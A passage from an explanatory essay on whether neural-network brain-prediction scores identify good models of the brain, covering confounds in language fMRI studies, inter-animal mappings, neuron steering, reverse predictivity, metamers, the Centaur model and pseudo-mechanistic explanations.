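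Schaeffer and colleagues are more critical of the whole approach. In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, they argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted neural predictivity as a substitute, and then overfitted to it. They begin with a case where the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit. A companion paper, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, calls for a more pluralistic approach.

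The spectral theory counts against the strongest sceptical view, that dimensionality alone produces the scores. ED depends only on the eigenvalues, and Canatar and colleagues found that eigenvalues alone do not determine the prediction error. Trained networks predicted IT better than untrained ones mainly because their patterns were better aligned with the brain's responses. In V1, however, training made little difference to the score. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that ED values are comparable only between networks of similar design, so a correlation within one family of networks cannot be used to work out how much of the gap between two very different models is due to dimensionality.

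### Changing the score without changing the function

In September 2026 a team showed how far a single network's score can move while its outputs stay almost the same. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from a trained network and looked for changes to its weights that leave its outputs alone. If δ is a small change to the weights, the mean squared change in the outputs is proportional to

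δᵀ H δ

where H, the Hessian, describes how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. This has the same form as the regression error above. A large network typically has a few combinations of weights that strongly affect its outputs and a great many that barely do. The method takes a small step along the insensitive combinations, corrects any drift in the outputs, and repeats. Researchers can also steer it, by choosing at each step the insensitive combination that most increases some other quantity.

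Huang and colleagues chose neural predictivity in IT as that quantity and applied the method to the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. One search lowered its IT score to 0.618 and another raised it to 0.719. This gap of 0.101 is larger than the 0.074 between the best and worst of seven different architectures. Each altered network still gave the same top label as the original for at least 94 per cent of images, and the scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed.

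The range of 0.10 applies to the images and recording sites that the team used for steering. On images and sites not used in the search, the range was 0.039, about half the spread among the seven architectures. So part of the gain was specific to the recordings used for steering, and the rest carried over. A smaller transformer, the lowest scorer of the seven, rose from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images.

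Neural predictivity is supposed to measure a network's internal activity, and that activity did change, so a defender of Brain-Score could argue that the score should have changed too. The result does more to weaken conclusions about a network's architecture or training that are drawn from its score. If two networks with the same design and nearly the same behaviour can differ in score by half as much as seven designs do, even on unseen data, then a modest lead on the leaderboard is poor evidence for the winner's design. The result does not show that ordinary training produces such differences by chance, because the team deliberately searched for them using the brain recordings as a guide. In the team's experiments with small networks on a memory task, independently trained networks were much more alike internally than those found by the steered searches.

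### Confounds in the language studies

The regression can also predict the recordings accurately while researchers misunderstand what its predictions are based on. The clearest examples come from the three sets of language recordings used in the 2021 comparison in which GPT2-XL scored highest.

People read three or four sentences on one subject in each of those passages. The 2021 study split individual sentences randomly between the training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. A model can therefore score better by treating neighbouring sentences as similar. Holding out whole passages, known as a contiguous split, prevents this.

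Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that does nothing but give each sentence a code that overlaps only with the codes of its neighbours in the same passage. With shuffled data, this model outscored GPT2-XL in both experiments in the passage data. It also accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other. On the recordings of people listening to stories, its R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

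Shuffling changed the ranking of the layers as well as inflating their scores. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted the passage recordings best with shuffled data, but the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Anyone who used the shuffled scores to choose the best layer and draw conclusions about the brain would have chosen the wrong one.

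In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), the journal version of a 2025 preprint, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues then rechecked the main claims of the 2021 study with contiguous splits. Models that read only from left to right, as GPT-2 does, no longer consistently outperformed those that see the whole sentence. Their apparent advantage on the passages also depended on how researchers summarised the network's activity for a sentence. Left-to-right models were significantly better in 51 per cent of comparisons when researchers used only the activity at the last word, but in fewer than 10 per cent when they averaged or summed it over all the words.

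The 2021 study's main conclusion rested on a correlation between how well models predict the next word and how well they predict brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues tested 36 of the original models and found that this correlation was significant only when they included simple word embeddings, which give each word a fixed code regardless of context. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction did not reliably go with better brain prediction.

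#### Why an untrained network scores above chance

Feghhi and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for the success of GPT2-XL with random weights, which had seemed to suggest that the architecture itself is brain-like. The first layer of a random network turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. The sum of these outputs is larger for longer sentences, so sentence length can be read from the network's activity. GPT-2 also adds a fixed code to each word for its position in the text, and even random codes make the network's activity similar for sentences at the same place in different passages.

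To compare explanations, the researchers fitted a simple model, the language model and the two together, and calculated how much of the language model's success the simple one accounts for:

Ω = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple model) / R² of the language model

If the language model explains 4 per cent of the variance, the simple model 3 per cent and both together 4.5 per cent, then the language model adds 1.5 percentage points to the simple model, and Ω is 1 − 1.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. For the untrained GPT2-XL on the passages, a simple model using sentence length and position gave an Ω of 98 per cent in one experiment and 100 per cent in the other. Hadidi and colleagues found similar results for all three sets of recordings, using position and the rate at which words appear. These results remove the evidence that those recordings seemed to give for a brain-like architecture.

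The trained network did better, but simple features also explained much of its success. Sentence length, position and fixed word codes accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the two passage experiments. For the recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent. On the stories, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance once they split the data properly. In the later analysis, its score was somewhat above zero, but position and word rate accounted for nearly all of that.

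The brain signal may still reflect language processing even when Ω is 82 per cent. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word, which the researchers who collected the data linked to the building up of the sentence's meaning. A model of word position would predict that rise as well as a model of meaning would. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the signal reflects position, content that varies with position, or both. But the overlap shows that these recordings are poorly suited to finding out which aspects of language a network shares with the brain.

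#### How far the criticism extends

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) and called it "unequivocally correct" about certain errors of method, but worried that readers would dismiss sound research along with the flawed work. He listed many studies that had used contiguous splits or entirely new test stories, and described the datasets from the 2021 study as unusual, with only five or ten participants and mostly short, artificial texts. He also pointed out that models better at predicting words predict the brain better in other recordings, including fMRI scans of 100 people and a smaller set in which each person listened to five hours of stories.

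Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions in the same way. They reviewed 28 other language studies that used different recordings, and only one had shuffled its data. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. The correction undoes a famous result but does not show that the relation is absent everywhere. However, splitting the data properly does not remove the effects of position, and few of the other studies have controlled for them.

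To test whether brain scores reflect language at all, Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, gave the sentences from one of the passage experiments to three transformers trained on protein sequences rather than language. These had learned to fill in missing amino acids, much as some language models learn to fill in missing words. None had a brain score above 0.03, while the text-trained models scored between 0.23 and 0.65.

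This makes it unlikely that a large transformer would do well on these recordings regardless of what it was trained on. But the result is compatible with most of what Feghhi and colleagues found. A network trained on amino acids probably can't tell English words apart very well, so the comparison cannot distinguish understanding a sentence from recording which words it contains. Parra does not say whether the splits kept passages together. Two of the three protein networks also encode position differently from the text models, although the third does not and scored just as badly.

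Parra also found that removing the position codes from language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4, and concluded that word order matters to the match with the brain. That may be right, but the same drop would occur if much of the score came from sentence length, because position codes averaged over a sentence also indicate its length.

### Using the mapping that links one animal to another

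One response to this flexibility is to make the mapping stricter, for instance by pairing each unit in the network with a single neuron. But real brains would fail this test against each other, because one person can have up to twice as many cortical neurons as another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the mappings between animals' brains as the standard for models. Yamins, who led the 2014 study of IT, is a co-author.

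The inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, one-to-one pairings are stricter than linear mappings, because every pairing is a linear mapping but most linear mappings are not pairings. Researchers first find the class by comparing animals with one another, then use it to compare a network with each animal and test whether the network's responses could be those of another member of the species.

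An animal must be able to serve as either the predictor or the target in such a comparison, so the mapping has to work in both directions. When a regression predicts the brain from a network, it can give zero weight to any feature the brain lacks, so extra features don't lower the network's score. But a regression from the brain to the network cannot predict those features, and the score falls. Requiring both directions therefore prevents a network from doing better merely by adding dimensions.

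Thobani and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial "animals", copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Linear regression mapped the units' outputs between copies only moderately well, but a linear mapping related the units' inputs, before the activation function was applied, almost perfectly. The activation function, a smooth curve called softplus, was making similar networks look different. The team therefore built a mapping that undoes the curve, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies the curve. It predicted one copy from another much better than linear regression did, and a far more flexible seven-layer network trained on a million examples did not substantially improve on it.

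A good mapping should also keep different areas apart. To measure this, the team compared a, the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other animals, with b, its average dissimilarity to other areas:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, s is 0.5. A very flexible mapping lowers b, because it can make any two areas look alike. A very strict mapping raises a, because it misses similarities between the same area in two animals. The mapping based on the activation function did better on this measure than linear regression, the seven-layer network or a near one-to-one matching. Thobani and colleagues conclude from this that predicting the brain accurately need not conflict with identifying its mechanism.

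The results from real brains are more modest. With recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the new mapping predicted one animal from the others somewhat better than linear regression did. With human fMRI it had no advantage, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many cells for the activation function's effect to be visible. Ridge regression, the method whose flexibility started the argument, was the best available mapping between people. Using it to predict the brain from the networks barely distinguished the models, but using it in reverse, to predict the networks from the brain, favoured one whose training encourages units with similar responses to sit near each other, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

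Comparing animals with each other also gives a more realistic ceiling for a model's score. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, the best networks reached 90 per cent of the consistency between mice, while a deep network previously used as a model of primate vision reached 56 per cent. These figures depend on the choice of mapping, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that the ranking of models varies with the measure of alignment. It proposes that a model should also reproduce the characteristic pattern of alignment between brain regions.

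The inter-animal method also has weaknesses. Networks with different random starting points may not differ in the ways real animals do, as Thobani and colleagues acknowledge. They tried only a handful of mappings, so a stricter one might do as well. Mapping in the reverse direction could unfairly penalise a network for a feature the brain does have, if the electrodes missed the neurons that carry it.

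The method also leaves some of the problems described above unsolved. Errors along directions that rarely vary still barely lower the score, whichever way the regression runs, as long as the stimuli stay the same. And if everyone's brain activity drifts in the same way during a story, the regression will predict that drift well from another person's activity, or from a network that happens to track it.

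## What do harder tests reveal about high-scoring models?

Two networks can predict equally well how a monkey's neurons respond to photographs, but one may be far better for controlling those neurons. Harder tests often separate models that ordinary scoring does not. Most of these tests replace everyday photographs or text with stimuli designed to expose a particular weakness, though one keeps the photographs and reverses the regression. Several high-scoring models have done badly on them.

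### Steering neurons with images

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that labels photographs. One had standard training, while the other had adversarial training, in which it learned to label pictures correctly despite small changes that pushed it towards a wrong label. The team recorded from two macaques' face patches, regions of IT cortex where many neurons respond strongly to faces. They used 800 photographs to fit an encoding model based on each network, and at many sites the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

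The researchers then tried to control how strongly the neurons fired. They chose ten photographs and the five most reliable recording sites. For each site, each model produced 11 altered versions of every photograph, with predicted responses that rose in regular steps from below the original's to above it. The method, called feature accentuation, works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects the predicted response, then changes the pixels accordingly. The monkey saw the images the next day. If a model has captured what a neuron responds to, the neuron's firing should rise from image to image as predicted.

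Firing followed the predictions more closely for images from the adversarially trained network than for images from the standard network. The mean correlation was 0.855 against 0.470 in the first monkey, and 0.711 against 0.308 in the second. Squaring these correlations suggests that, roughly, the adversarially trained network's predictions accounted for 73 and 51 per cent of the variation in firing along each series of images, and the standard network's for 22 and 9 per cent.

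This comparison could be unfair, because each network made its own images and responses to the standard network's images may have been harder to predict. Prince and colleagues therefore tested both networks on the same new images, made so that one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Its altered images mostly emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

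The experiment was small, with two networks and five sites per animal, all in face patches. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a model predicts 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second and the neuron fires at 14, 15 and 16, the correlation is 1, even though the firing rate rose by only 2 spikes per second instead of the predicted 20.

A larger experiment extended the test to ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from areas V3 and V4 as well as IT. Wang (2025), a conference abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that all the networks except AlexNet, the oldest design, predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. But the images made from them looked very different, and adversarially trained networks were consistently the best at steering, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. This advantage held for both vision transformers and convolutional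 networks. The Kempner Institute's October 2026 announcement of the study, *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, describes target firing rates far beyond the neurons' natural range.

According to Wang and colleagues, the networks that failed tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons, as their regression theory predicts. A failure is therefore evidence against the combination of a network and its fitted weights, and the same network might pass if its weights were fitted differently.

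Some models pass harder tests. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review, describes how Bashivan and colleagues used a network to synthesise texture-like patterns that made sites in V4 fire 39 per cent above the highest rate for natural images. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports a more difficult test, altering images to shift the activity of a whole population of IT neurons in a direction chosen beforehand, for example by increasing the response at some sites while leaving the rest unchanged. The measured changes agreed quantitatively with the predicted ones. A model that only interpolated between familiar photographs would be unlikely to produce these results.

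### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar kept the usual images but reversed the regression, using recordings from macaque IT to predict a network's units. If a network represents objects as a monkey does, the monkey's neurons should predict the network's units about as well as the units predict the neurons. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images included 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations.

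Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Muzellec and Kar took this to mean that the networks represent things that IT does not. The electrodes may instead have sampled too few neurons to predict much of anything, but this is less likely because two monkeys' neurons predicted each other's responses about equally well. Still, electrodes in similar places may have missed the same kinds of neuron in both animals.

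*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that network units whose activity could be predicted well from neurons were more accurate than poorly predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. Behaviour played no part in choosing the units, so this is independent evidence that reverse predictivity picks out something the network and the brain share.

*Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that increasing a network's capacity, or optimising it for a single task, made it better at predicting neurons but made the neurons worse at predicting it. One would expect this if extra dimensions help a network to predict the brain, as Elmoznino and Bonner's results suggest, since only the reverse regression, from neurons to network, penalises dimensions that the brain lacks.

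Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to close the gap by changing how a network learns. Their network learned to give similar codes to two altered copies of a photograph and different codes to different photographs. They added a penalty that controls how quickly variance falls from a layer's strongest pattern of activity to its weaker ones:

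λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

Here λᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th pattern. If α is 0.5, the tenth pattern has about a third of the variance of the first, and if α is 1, it has a tenth. A larger α therefore concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. In the networks with the largest values of α, the share of the units' variance that the neurons explained rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

To combine the two directions, Kostousov and colleagues used an index from Muzellec and Kar's work:

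B = 2FR / (F + R)

F is the percentage of variance the network explains in the neurons, and R is the percentage the neurons explain in the network. The index, B, is low if either is low, so a network with an F of 50 and an R of 12 has a B of only 19. The penalty raised B from about 20 to 31 per cent but lowered F. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest, although their averages imply that F fell from more than 40 per cent to about 33. Some drop in F is hard to avoid, but a high R is no use alone. A network with a single unit that the neurons predicted perfectly would have an R of 100 per cent and explain very little about IT.

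Adversarial training seems to help here too. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that adversarially trained networks had higher reverse predictivity in Muzellec and Kar's study. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks pick up many brittle features, which help with their training images but do not generalise. Steering neurons and reversing the regression are very different tests, so their agreement is better evidence for this explanation than either result alone. Despite the mismatch, Muzellec still considers the networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses available about how the brain works.

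### Images that make models disagree

When every model predicts the same response, observing that response cannot show which model is better. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models both label nearly all ordinary digits correctly. An image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 is far more informative, because a person's answer will agree with at most one of them.

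Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced such "controversial stimuli" in a 2020 paper of that name. To make one, a computer starts with an image of random noise and changes its pixels to maximise

min{ pA(3), 1 − pA(7), pB(7), 1 − pB(3) }

where pA(3) is the probability that model A assigns to the image containing a 3, and so on. The minimum is high only if A confidently accepts the 3 and rejects the 7 while B does the opposite. Suppose the four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9. The image scores 0.8, and the search next tries to make B more confident of the 7. An ordinary 7 scores close to zero, since neither model takes it for a 3.

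A person's answer helps distinguish two models only if the models gave it different probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, if model A gives a 90 per cent chance that a person will answer "3" and model B gives a 10 per cent chance, a single answer of "3" multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. For an ordinary digit, both models might give the person's answer a 99 per cent chance, and the odds would not change.

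People in the experiment judged how likely it was that each digit was present. A generative model best matched their judgements. It learns what images of each digit look like and finds the digit that could best have produced a given image, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to tell the digits apart. A hybrid of the two approaches was the best match for small photographs of objects. None of the models fully accounted for people's answers. Golan and Kriegeskorte, with other colleagues, later applied the method to pairs of sentences, asking people which sentence was more likely to occur. GPT-2 agreed with people more than the other models did, but the method also uncovered many pairs that GPT-2 got wrong.

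The method can only rank the models being compared, and it cannot expose an error they all make. If every model relies on texture where people rely on shape, searching for disagreements among the models is unlikely to reveal that error.

### Images that a model cannot tell apart

Metamers can reveal such errors because they test a single model against people. The term comes from the study of colour, where a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light because both produce the same responses in the eye's three types of cone. Such matches show which differences in light the eye discards.

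Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They began with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in one stage of a network as a real photograph or sound. From that stage onwards, the network's responses to the two were practically the same. If the network discards the same information as a person, a metamer made from a photograph of a dog should still look like a dog to a person.

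Metamers from the late stages of many networks were completely unrecognisable to people, in both vision and hearing. Adversarial training and some other changes made them easier to recognise but did not remove the mismatch with people. Other networks also often failed to recognise a given network's metamers, which means that each network had become insensitive to some differences in a way that was specific to it and not required by the task. How well a network predicted brain activity did not determine how recognisable its metamers were, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

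In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) made metamers for complete encoding models, including the regression. They fitted 80 networks from 15 architectural families to fMRI scans of eight people, separately for V1 and V4. For each family, they synthesised images that should leave the predicted brain response unchanged, and checked whether the predictions of models from other families also stayed the same. They scaled the difference in predicted response so that 0 means no difference and 1 is the average difference between the responses predicted for two unrelated photographs. The mean difference was 0.087 within the family used to make the image and 0.413 in other families.

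Some of this gap is inevitable, because the search worked directly on the first family's predictions. But 0.413 is large for models fitted to the same brain scans, so the families disagree substantially about which changes to an image the visual cortex would ignore. Ono and colleagues compared the models' predictions only with each other. At most one of two conflicting predictions can be right, and scanning people while they look at these images would show which, if either.

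### Sentences with the same words

Swapping two nouns can be enough to make a language test harder. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a model that only adds up the meanings of words represents them identically. In ordinary passages, the words alone usually indicate what a sentence is about, so a model can predict brain activity fairly well without representing who did what to whom.

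*When word order matters*, a study in the journal eLife, used 108 sentences designed to separate word meaning from sentence structure. Thirty people read them in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which gives finer detail than the usual 3-tesla machines. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and later language models, matched the brain's representations better than models that ignored word order. But every transformer did poorly overall, and significantly worse than models designed explicitly to encode the relations between words.

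The eLife study partly supports Parra's conclusion that word order matters to the match between language models and brains, because transformers beat models without word order. But it also suggests that transformers give structure less weight than the brain does. They may still contain information about structure, since a language model can usually answer the question "who chased whom?" That information could take the form of a small difference between two representations that otherwise reflect the same words. One of eLife's reviewers judged the evidence solid but noted how tightly controlled the sentences were. That control makes the comparison possible, but it leaves open how much structure matters to the brain's response to an ordinary story.

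### Experiments or benchmarks?

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues think neuroscientists should rely much more on experiments of this sort. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), they argue that a benchmark (a fixed dataset and scoring rule) cannot show which features of the stimuli produced a good prediction. In photographs, shape, texture, colour and background vary together. A network that uses texture may predict the responses of a brain that uses shape, because furry textures usually come with animal shapes. A controlled experiment changes one feature and holds the others constant.

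In a well-known 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that mixed the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent of a standard ResNet-50's, although both label ordinary photographs of cats correctly. Bowers and colleagues survey many other findings from psychology, such as how people group lines into objects, and conclude that deep networks account for almost none of them.

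The journal published replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins, Martin Schrimpf and others objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and that explaining one phenomenon at a time would leave the field with small models that nobody could compare. A network can at least make a prediction for any image. They also saw no conflict between experiments and benchmarks, since Brain-Score could include the results of controlled experiments and test every model on them. Golan, Kriegeskorte and others replied that deep neural networks are more like a language in which researchers can state many hypotheses, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one.

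Bowers's own group has since helped to put the proposal into practice with *MindSet: Vision*, a toolbox of images for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology. This answers much of the original complaint, as long as the scoring preserves the comparison that each experiment was designed to make. If a network gets full marks on nine experiments and zero on a tenth, which tests shape, its average is 90 per cent, but the failure may be the most important result. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, the informative measure is whether changing the shape changes the network's answer, and overall accuracy does not show this.

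Results from existing benchmarks give some support to each side. Mineault notes that networks still explain only about half of the variance in IT, much as they did ten years ago, and that there is no sign that training on larger and more varied datasets will solve this. Competition on scores has not produced steady progress. But researchers learned this by scoring many models on shared recordings, which would be difficult with a separate small model for every experiment.

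### Centaur and human choices

The same dispute has arisen over a model of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), its training data included more than ten million choices from 160 experiments on topics such as memory, learning and gambling. Binz's team wrote out each participant's whole session as text, starting with the instructions and then listing every choice and its result. They kept Llama's original weights and trained a small number of additional ones.

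Binz and colleagues scored each model by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44 for people whose data was not used in training, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third option to a choice between two, or used a kind of logic problem that was not in its training. Its internal activity also predicted people's brain activity better after training than before. Binz and colleagues proposed Centaur as a candidate for a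 unified model of human cognition.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur's predictions depended on understanding the tasks. They removed the instructions, removed all the text except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to give the same letter every time. A person would obey that order, so a model of a person should predict the same letter throughout and fit the original participants' choices badly. Yet Centaur's predictions often still fitted those choices better than the cognitive models' did. Centaur seems to have relied heavily on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a participant's habit of repeating a choice that was just rewarded.

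Centaur generally predicted best with the original instructions, so they did have an effect. The test with the false instruction is also somewhat harsh, because participants in every training transcript roughly followed their instructions, so Centaur had no examples of behavior that conflicted with them. Still, a model of cognition should cope with a new instruction, since people can. Bowers and another group of colleagues found a different failure in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could reproduce 256, which it could not do if it shared the mechanism of human short-term memory.

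Da Pelo and colleagues focused on one experiment, the two-step task, which Binz's team had used to compare Centaur with both behaviour and brain scans. In a common version, a player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure where it lands. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other's. Suppose the first spaceship flies to the second's planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the first spaceship again. Someone who keeps the usual routes in mind will switch to the second, which is more likely to return to that planet. Researchers can therefore use the choices to infer how a person decides, and most people's choices show a mixture of the two strategies.

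Other language models, with no training on people's choices, predicted behaviour in this task about as well as Centaur once Da Pelo and colleagues described the task's structure to them. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the special training could also match the brain scans closely, so neither result depended on what Centaur had learned from its ten million choices. But the other models were also large language models, so their similar performance does not show that a very different kind of system would do equally well. The comparison also covers only one task, while Centaur's main achievement is its breadth.

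Da Pelo and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy", which means explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we should expect a close match whatever goes on inside it. Similarly, a network can forecast planets' orbits accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity.

Binz and colleagues address the problem of explanation by using Centaur to guide the building of simpler models. They look for choices that Centaur predicts and a model that people can understand does not. Since those choices are predictable, the simpler model must be missing something. In one example, people chose between two products using ratings from several experts. An AI system proposed a verbal account of their strategy, and the researchers turned it into a formal model, which they improved by examining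 the choices that only Centaur had predicted. The final version fitted about as well as Centaur and consisted of a few rules that a person can read. This use of Centaur requires only that it predict well, and most of the criticisms do not undermine it. However, it does not establish the stronger claim that Centaur is itself a model of how people think.

### Identical responses from different mechanisms

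These tests can reject a model or rank one above another, but a model could pass them all and still work differently from the brain. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) sets out what researchers can claim about language models from different kinds of evidence. Predicting new recordings shows only that a model contains information useful for predicting them. To claim that a particular model has an advantage, researchers must show that it beats a control with matched capacity and context. To link the prediction to a specific computation, they must remove that computation from the model and see whether the prediction worsens selectively. Even this last step changes only the model, and the brain might produce the same activity in another way.

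Two different mechanisms can produce exactly the same output. Suppose an image drives two cells at rates a and b, and a third cell fires at whichever rate is higher. In one circuit, the stronger input blocks the weaker one. In another, one intermediate cell fires at a + b and a second fires at |a − b|. The third cell then fires at half the total of those two rates, which always equals the higher of a and b. If a is 6 and b is 2, the intermediate cells fire at 8 and 4, and the third cell fires at 6.

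The two circuits give the same output for every image, so any image that steers one will steer the other, and their metamers are the same. Reverse predictivity doesn't separate them either, because a linear regression on the first circuit's cells can predict every cell in the second, including the one that carries the difference |a − b|, which is exactly twice the third cell's rate minus a minus b. An experimenter could tell the circuits apart by silencing that difference cell, which only the second circuit has. The third cell's rate would then drop from 6 to 4.

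## How do descriptive words come to pass for mechanisms?

If a word already seems to explain how a circuit works, researchers won't silence a cell to find out. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Doctors examining a candidate in mock Latin ask him why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud.

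The answer explains nothing because a dormitive virtue is a power to cause sleep, which everyone in the room already knew opium had. It gives no clue to what would counteract the drug. A modern pharmacologist can explain that the morphine in opium binds to receptors on certain neurons and makes them less likely to fire, so a drug that occupies those receptors without activating them should undo morphine's effects. Naloxone does this, which is why paramedics use it to treat opioid overdoses.

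The candidate's reply does make one claim that could have been false, that the cause lies in the opium and not in, say, the patient's expectations. The doctors were wrong to think this settled the question. Someone who treated the phrase as a placeholder could still look for the active ingredient, and in the early nineteenth century the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine.

### Labels, conditions and brain areas

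In *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel (2019) argues that most supposed explanations in these fields assign a phenomenon to a broader class that nobody understands any better, list the conditions in which it is likely to occur, or name some brain activity that accompanies it.

Descriptive words such as "salience" can pass for mechanisms. Saying that a red coat in a grey crowd catches the eye because it is salient only repeats the observation if "salient" means "likely to attract attention". The word becomes more useful when researchers define it independently of what attracts attention. In 1998 Laurent Itti and colleagues calculated salience from local contrasts in colour, brightness and orientation, so their model could make testable predictions about where people would look in a new picture.

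Research on stimulus-response compatibility shows how a list of conditions can take the place of an explanation. People press a left-hand key faster when the signal appears on the left, even if they are supposed to respond only to its colour. In 1990 Sylvan Kornblum and colleagues sorted such effects into categories according to which features of the stimulus and response overlap. Their model helps predict when the effect will occur. But Hommel objects that it assumes an irrelevant feature, such as the signal's position, activates a response, when the question was how it does so.

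Hommel's own theory is that perception and action share codes. Seeing something on the left activates a code for "left", which is also part of the plan for a leftward action. The theory also predicts that responses depend on the effect a person intends. In a 1993 experiment, Hommel had people press keys that each switched on a light on the opposite side. When the instructions described the task as switching on lights, people responded faster if the signal was on the same side as the light, not the key. The categories alone would not explain why a change of intention reverses which side is faster.

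The third substitute, correlated brain activity, is common in research on how people understand each other's minds. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is often active when people predict the actions of someone with a false belief, such as a person who left the room before someone else moved an object. Hommel criticises the idea that having this region is enough to explain the ability. The region may well contribute, but an explanation would have to include what input it receives and how it processes that input.

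Even an intervention may locate a mechanism without showing how it works. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues disrupted the right temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses, and participants then gave less weight to people's intentions when judging failed attempts to cause harm. This is better evidence than a correlation, but van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, would still place such findings in a "premechanism stage", because they do not describe how parts of the region interact to produce the judgement. Van Bree contrasts such findings with computer memory, where engineers know both the rules for reading and writing data and how transistors implement those rules.

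Hommel chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how many explanations fit the pattern, so the cases do not show that most explanations fit it. Locating a mechanism is also an achievement, and usually a necessary step towards describing it.

### Verbs that cover a gap

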